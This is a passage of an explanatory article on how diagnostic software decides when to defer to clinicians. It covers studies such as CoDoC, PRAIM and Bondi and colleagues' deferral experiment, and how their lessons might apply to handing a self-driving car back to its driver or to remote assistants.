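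CoDoC, a system from Google and DeepMind, learns which thresholds to use for deferral. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues describe it in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (2022), a preprint of a study that appeared in Nature Medicine in 2023. CoDoC learns from the diagnostic software's confidence score, the clinicians' decision and the true diagnosis in each past case. It then defers to clinicians at scores where they have tended to do better than the software. With few cancers to learn from, many different thresholds fit the past cases equally well, so CoDoC smooths the data before choosing.

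In a simulation with mammograms from 25,856 British women, CoDoC had a sensitivity of 68.3% and a specificity of 96.9%, compared with 67.6% and 96.1% for double reading. It needed 0.7 human readings per case instead of 2.1. With different thresholds, it raised sensitivity to 71.0% but lowered specificity to 95.1%.

Deferral did not always help. Dvijotham and colleagues also tested CoDoC on chest X-rays from tuberculosis screening in Bangladesh, with diagnostic software from five manufacturers. It reduced false positives for three of the products. For the two most accurate products, they allowed CoDoC up to ten separate ranges of scores in which to defer, and even fitted it to the test cases. Deferral still gained almost nothing, because the radiologists did better than the software in hardly any range of scores. In such a case, a better threshold can't make deferral worthwhile.

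### Why recorded decisions can mislead

Suppose a radiologist read 10,000 mammograms last year. A simulation removes the 6,000 that the software classifies as clearly normal and counts her recorded answers for the other 4,000. This is better than using her average error rate, because her answers reflect how difficult each mammogram was. But it assumes that she would have given the same answers if she had seen only those 4,000.

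Her answers might change because cancer would be more common in the mammograms she read. In PRAIM, screening found 6.2 cancers per 1,000 women overall, but about 14 per 1,000 among those whose mammograms had no "normal" tag. A radiologist who finds cancer more often may become more suspicious and recall more healthy women. She may also tire sooner without easy images in between, or read more carefully because she has fewer to read. We can't tell from the old records which effect is strongest.

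Leibig and colleagues also had to assume in their simulation that radiologists would accept every classification the software was confident about. In PRAIM, radiologists accepted fewer than half of the safety-net warnings they were shown. Nobody yet knows how many of the rejected warnings were correct, so the simulation could have overestimated or underestimated the benefit of deferral.

Old records are also incomplete. If only the software flags a mammogram as suspicious, the records contain no follow-up tests to show whether it was right. Leibig and colleagues included only cancers that screening had found, so their simulation couldn't count any cancer that the software detected but both radiologists had missed.

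Research in the UK raises similar doubts. HospiMedica's *AI Boosts Breast Cancer Detection and Cuts Screening Workload* reports that using software as the second reader raised detection from 7.54 to 9.33 cancers per 1,000 women in a retrospective study. In UK screening, a further reading can settle disagreements between the first two readers. In a simulated review described in Google's *How AI can improve breast cancer detection in the UK*, the specialists who settled these disagreements sometimes overruled the software when it had correctly detected a cancer. A woman may therefore not be recalled even when the software has detected her cancer.

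### Accuracy on deferred cases

In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) tested whether people answer differently when they know that software has deferred. The task was to say whether an animal was present in images from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti. Their software deferred about 1% of the images. It was right on 97.8% of the images it kept but would have been right on only 57.7% of those it deferred.

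They then showed 80 deferred images to each of 198 people recruited online, who did not know that the software had deferred all of them. The software had classified half of the 80 correctly. Each image came with the software's prediction, a statement that it had deferred, both, or neither.

People were right on 58.4% of the images when they got no message and on 61.9% when they were told only that the software had deferred. Bondi and colleagues suggest that people concentrated harder because they expected a difficult image, but did not measure how long people took. Showing people the software's prediction lowered average accuracy from 60.2% to 57.8%.

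Wrong predictions caused the harm. On images the software misclassified, people who saw only its prediction were right 41.9% of the time, compared with 50.6% when people saw the other messages. Correct predictions helped less, because people already tended to get those images right. People also followed the prediction more often when they were unsure.

People tended to fail on the same images as the software. When they saw no prediction, they were right on 66.3% of the images it had classified correctly but only 50.5% of those it had misclassified, which is no better than guessing between the two possible answers. If a monitor had sent exactly the software's errors to these people, they would have corrected only about half of them, while reversing the software's answers would have corrected them all.

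Bondi and colleagues don't expect the same messages to work best for every task. Two experts on the Serengeti images also did better when they knew that the software had deferred, but its predictions affected them slightly differently. The experiment shows that a designer can't assume a person's error rate is unaffected by what the software tells them when it defers. A car that displayed "no stop sign detected" when it handed over in fog might make the driver less likely to look for one. PRAIM avoided part of this problem by showing a warning only after the radiologist had made a first judgment.

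### New hospitals and new software

A threshold chosen at one hospital may fail at another because the patients, staff or scanners are different. Leibig and colleagues tested this by keeping their thresholds unchanged at the two new sites, and the benefit persisted. With the pair at 97% and 98%, sensitivity was 2.6 percentage points higher than a radiologist's at the new sites and 4.0 points higher on new patients at the original ones. Specificity was 1.0 and 0.5 points higher, respectively.

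It also held for scanners from three manufacturers. But the tests excluded all other manufacturers' scanners, which had produced 12.3% of the images, so the results provide little evidence of how the thresholds would work with unfamiliar equipment.

Dvijotham and colleagues applied diagnostic software trained on British and American mammograms to patients from an American screening centre that was new to it, and its accuracy fell. They then retrained only the part of CoDoC that decides when to defer, using 8,783 local cases with known outcomes. CoDoC's sensitivity was then 6.9 percentage points higher than a single radiologist's, although the confidence interval ran from 0.4 to 13.2. They report that 40 local cases were enough for an improvement. This suggests that a hospital can adapt its thresholds without retraining the diagnostic software. The test doesn't show whether a system can detect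 a shift and adjust before anyone has labelled local cases.

A software update can also change which cases a threshold selects. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared the version that MASAI used with a newer one. The share of cancers found at screening that scored 10 rose from 87.1% to 93.5%. Under the same rule for double reading, the share of these cancers seen by only one radiologist would fall from 12.9% to 6.5%. The update didn't help with interval cancers, since about 45% of them scored 10 with either version.

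PRAIM gives a rough idea of how well thresholds hold in routine use. The developers had set them on older German data to tag 60% of mammograms as normal and to trigger the safety net for 1.5%. In use, the shares were 56.7% and 1.5%, even though the sites used equipment from five manufacturers and the models were updated three times. Stable shares don't prove that the error rates were stable. A site can check its error rates without risk to patients by running the software in the background and comparing its results with later diagnoses. Google Research's *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning* describes a deployment at 12 British sites in which the software processed 9,266 cases without affecting care.

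### Trials of a workflow and trials of a threshold

MASAI compared two complete ways of screening. Every woman in the software group had the same threshold, so the trial can't show whether double reading should begin at a score of 9 or 10. PRAIM also used fixed thresholds apart from changes that came with software updates.

Other screening studies have compared workflows. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD, in which software read mammograms alongside two radiologists and sent any above a preset score to the consensus conference. Eisemann and colleagues report that one radiologist plus the software found 4% more cancers than two radiologists and recalled 4% fewer women. The ASCO Post's *AI Integration in Breast Cancer Screening Increases Detection Rate, Reduces Work Burden* reports that in the British GEMINI study, detection rose by 10.4% and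 workload fell by up to 31%, depending on the workflow.

None of these studies is known to have randomly assigned patients to different thresholds. The closest comparisons come from Leibig and colleagues, who simulated pairs of thresholds using recorded decisions.

A trial of the threshold could be more focused than MASAI. If a programme is deciding whether double reading should start at 9 or 10, only women with a score of 9 would be treated differently. The programme could randomly assign half of them a second reader and leave everyone else's screening unchanged. But the trial would have to be very large to detect a difference in harm, because cancers are rare at these scores. With the older version of the software, 12.9% of the cancers found at screening scored below 10. In a programme that finds 6 cancers per 1,000 women, that is fewer than one per 1,000 women, spread over scores 1 to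 9.

### From the reading room to the road

Handing a moving car to its driver is likely to bring smaller benefits than those found in breast screening. In PRAIM, radiologists spent a median of 30 seconds on mammograms that the software had left unclassified and 99 seconds on those with a safety-net warning. At 30 m/s, a car travels 900 metres in 30 seconds and almost three kilometres in 99. The mammogram also stays the same while the radiologist looks at it, and she can ask a colleague.

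A handover in screening takes staff time but doesn't put the patient in immediate danger. The loss from the handover itself in the threshold rule is therefore small compared with the loss from a missed cancer, so a programme can tolerate many false handovers. In a car, the handover can cause a crash, and drivers who have been reading a newspaper are less prepared to take over than radiologists, whose job is to read images.

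The methods of these trials apply to driving better than their results do. A carmaker that uses old recordings of attentive drivers to estimate how well people handle deferred cases assumes, like a hospital that reuses old readings, that people will perform the same way when software defers to them. It could instead test drivers in a simulator on the scenes where the software defers, with the alert they would actually receive. Comparisons of crashes with driver assistance on and off can also be biased in the same way as PRAIM, because drivers may switch the system on mainly where driving is easy.

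In driving, the closest equivalent to a radiologist is a remote assistant who answers a question from a stopped car. A company could require a second assistant to agree on dangerous questions, such as the one about the school bus in Austin, much as MASAI used a second reader for high scores. It could test this by randomly assigning such questions to one assistant or two, then checking the answers against the recordings. The test would also show how often both assistants make the same mistake.
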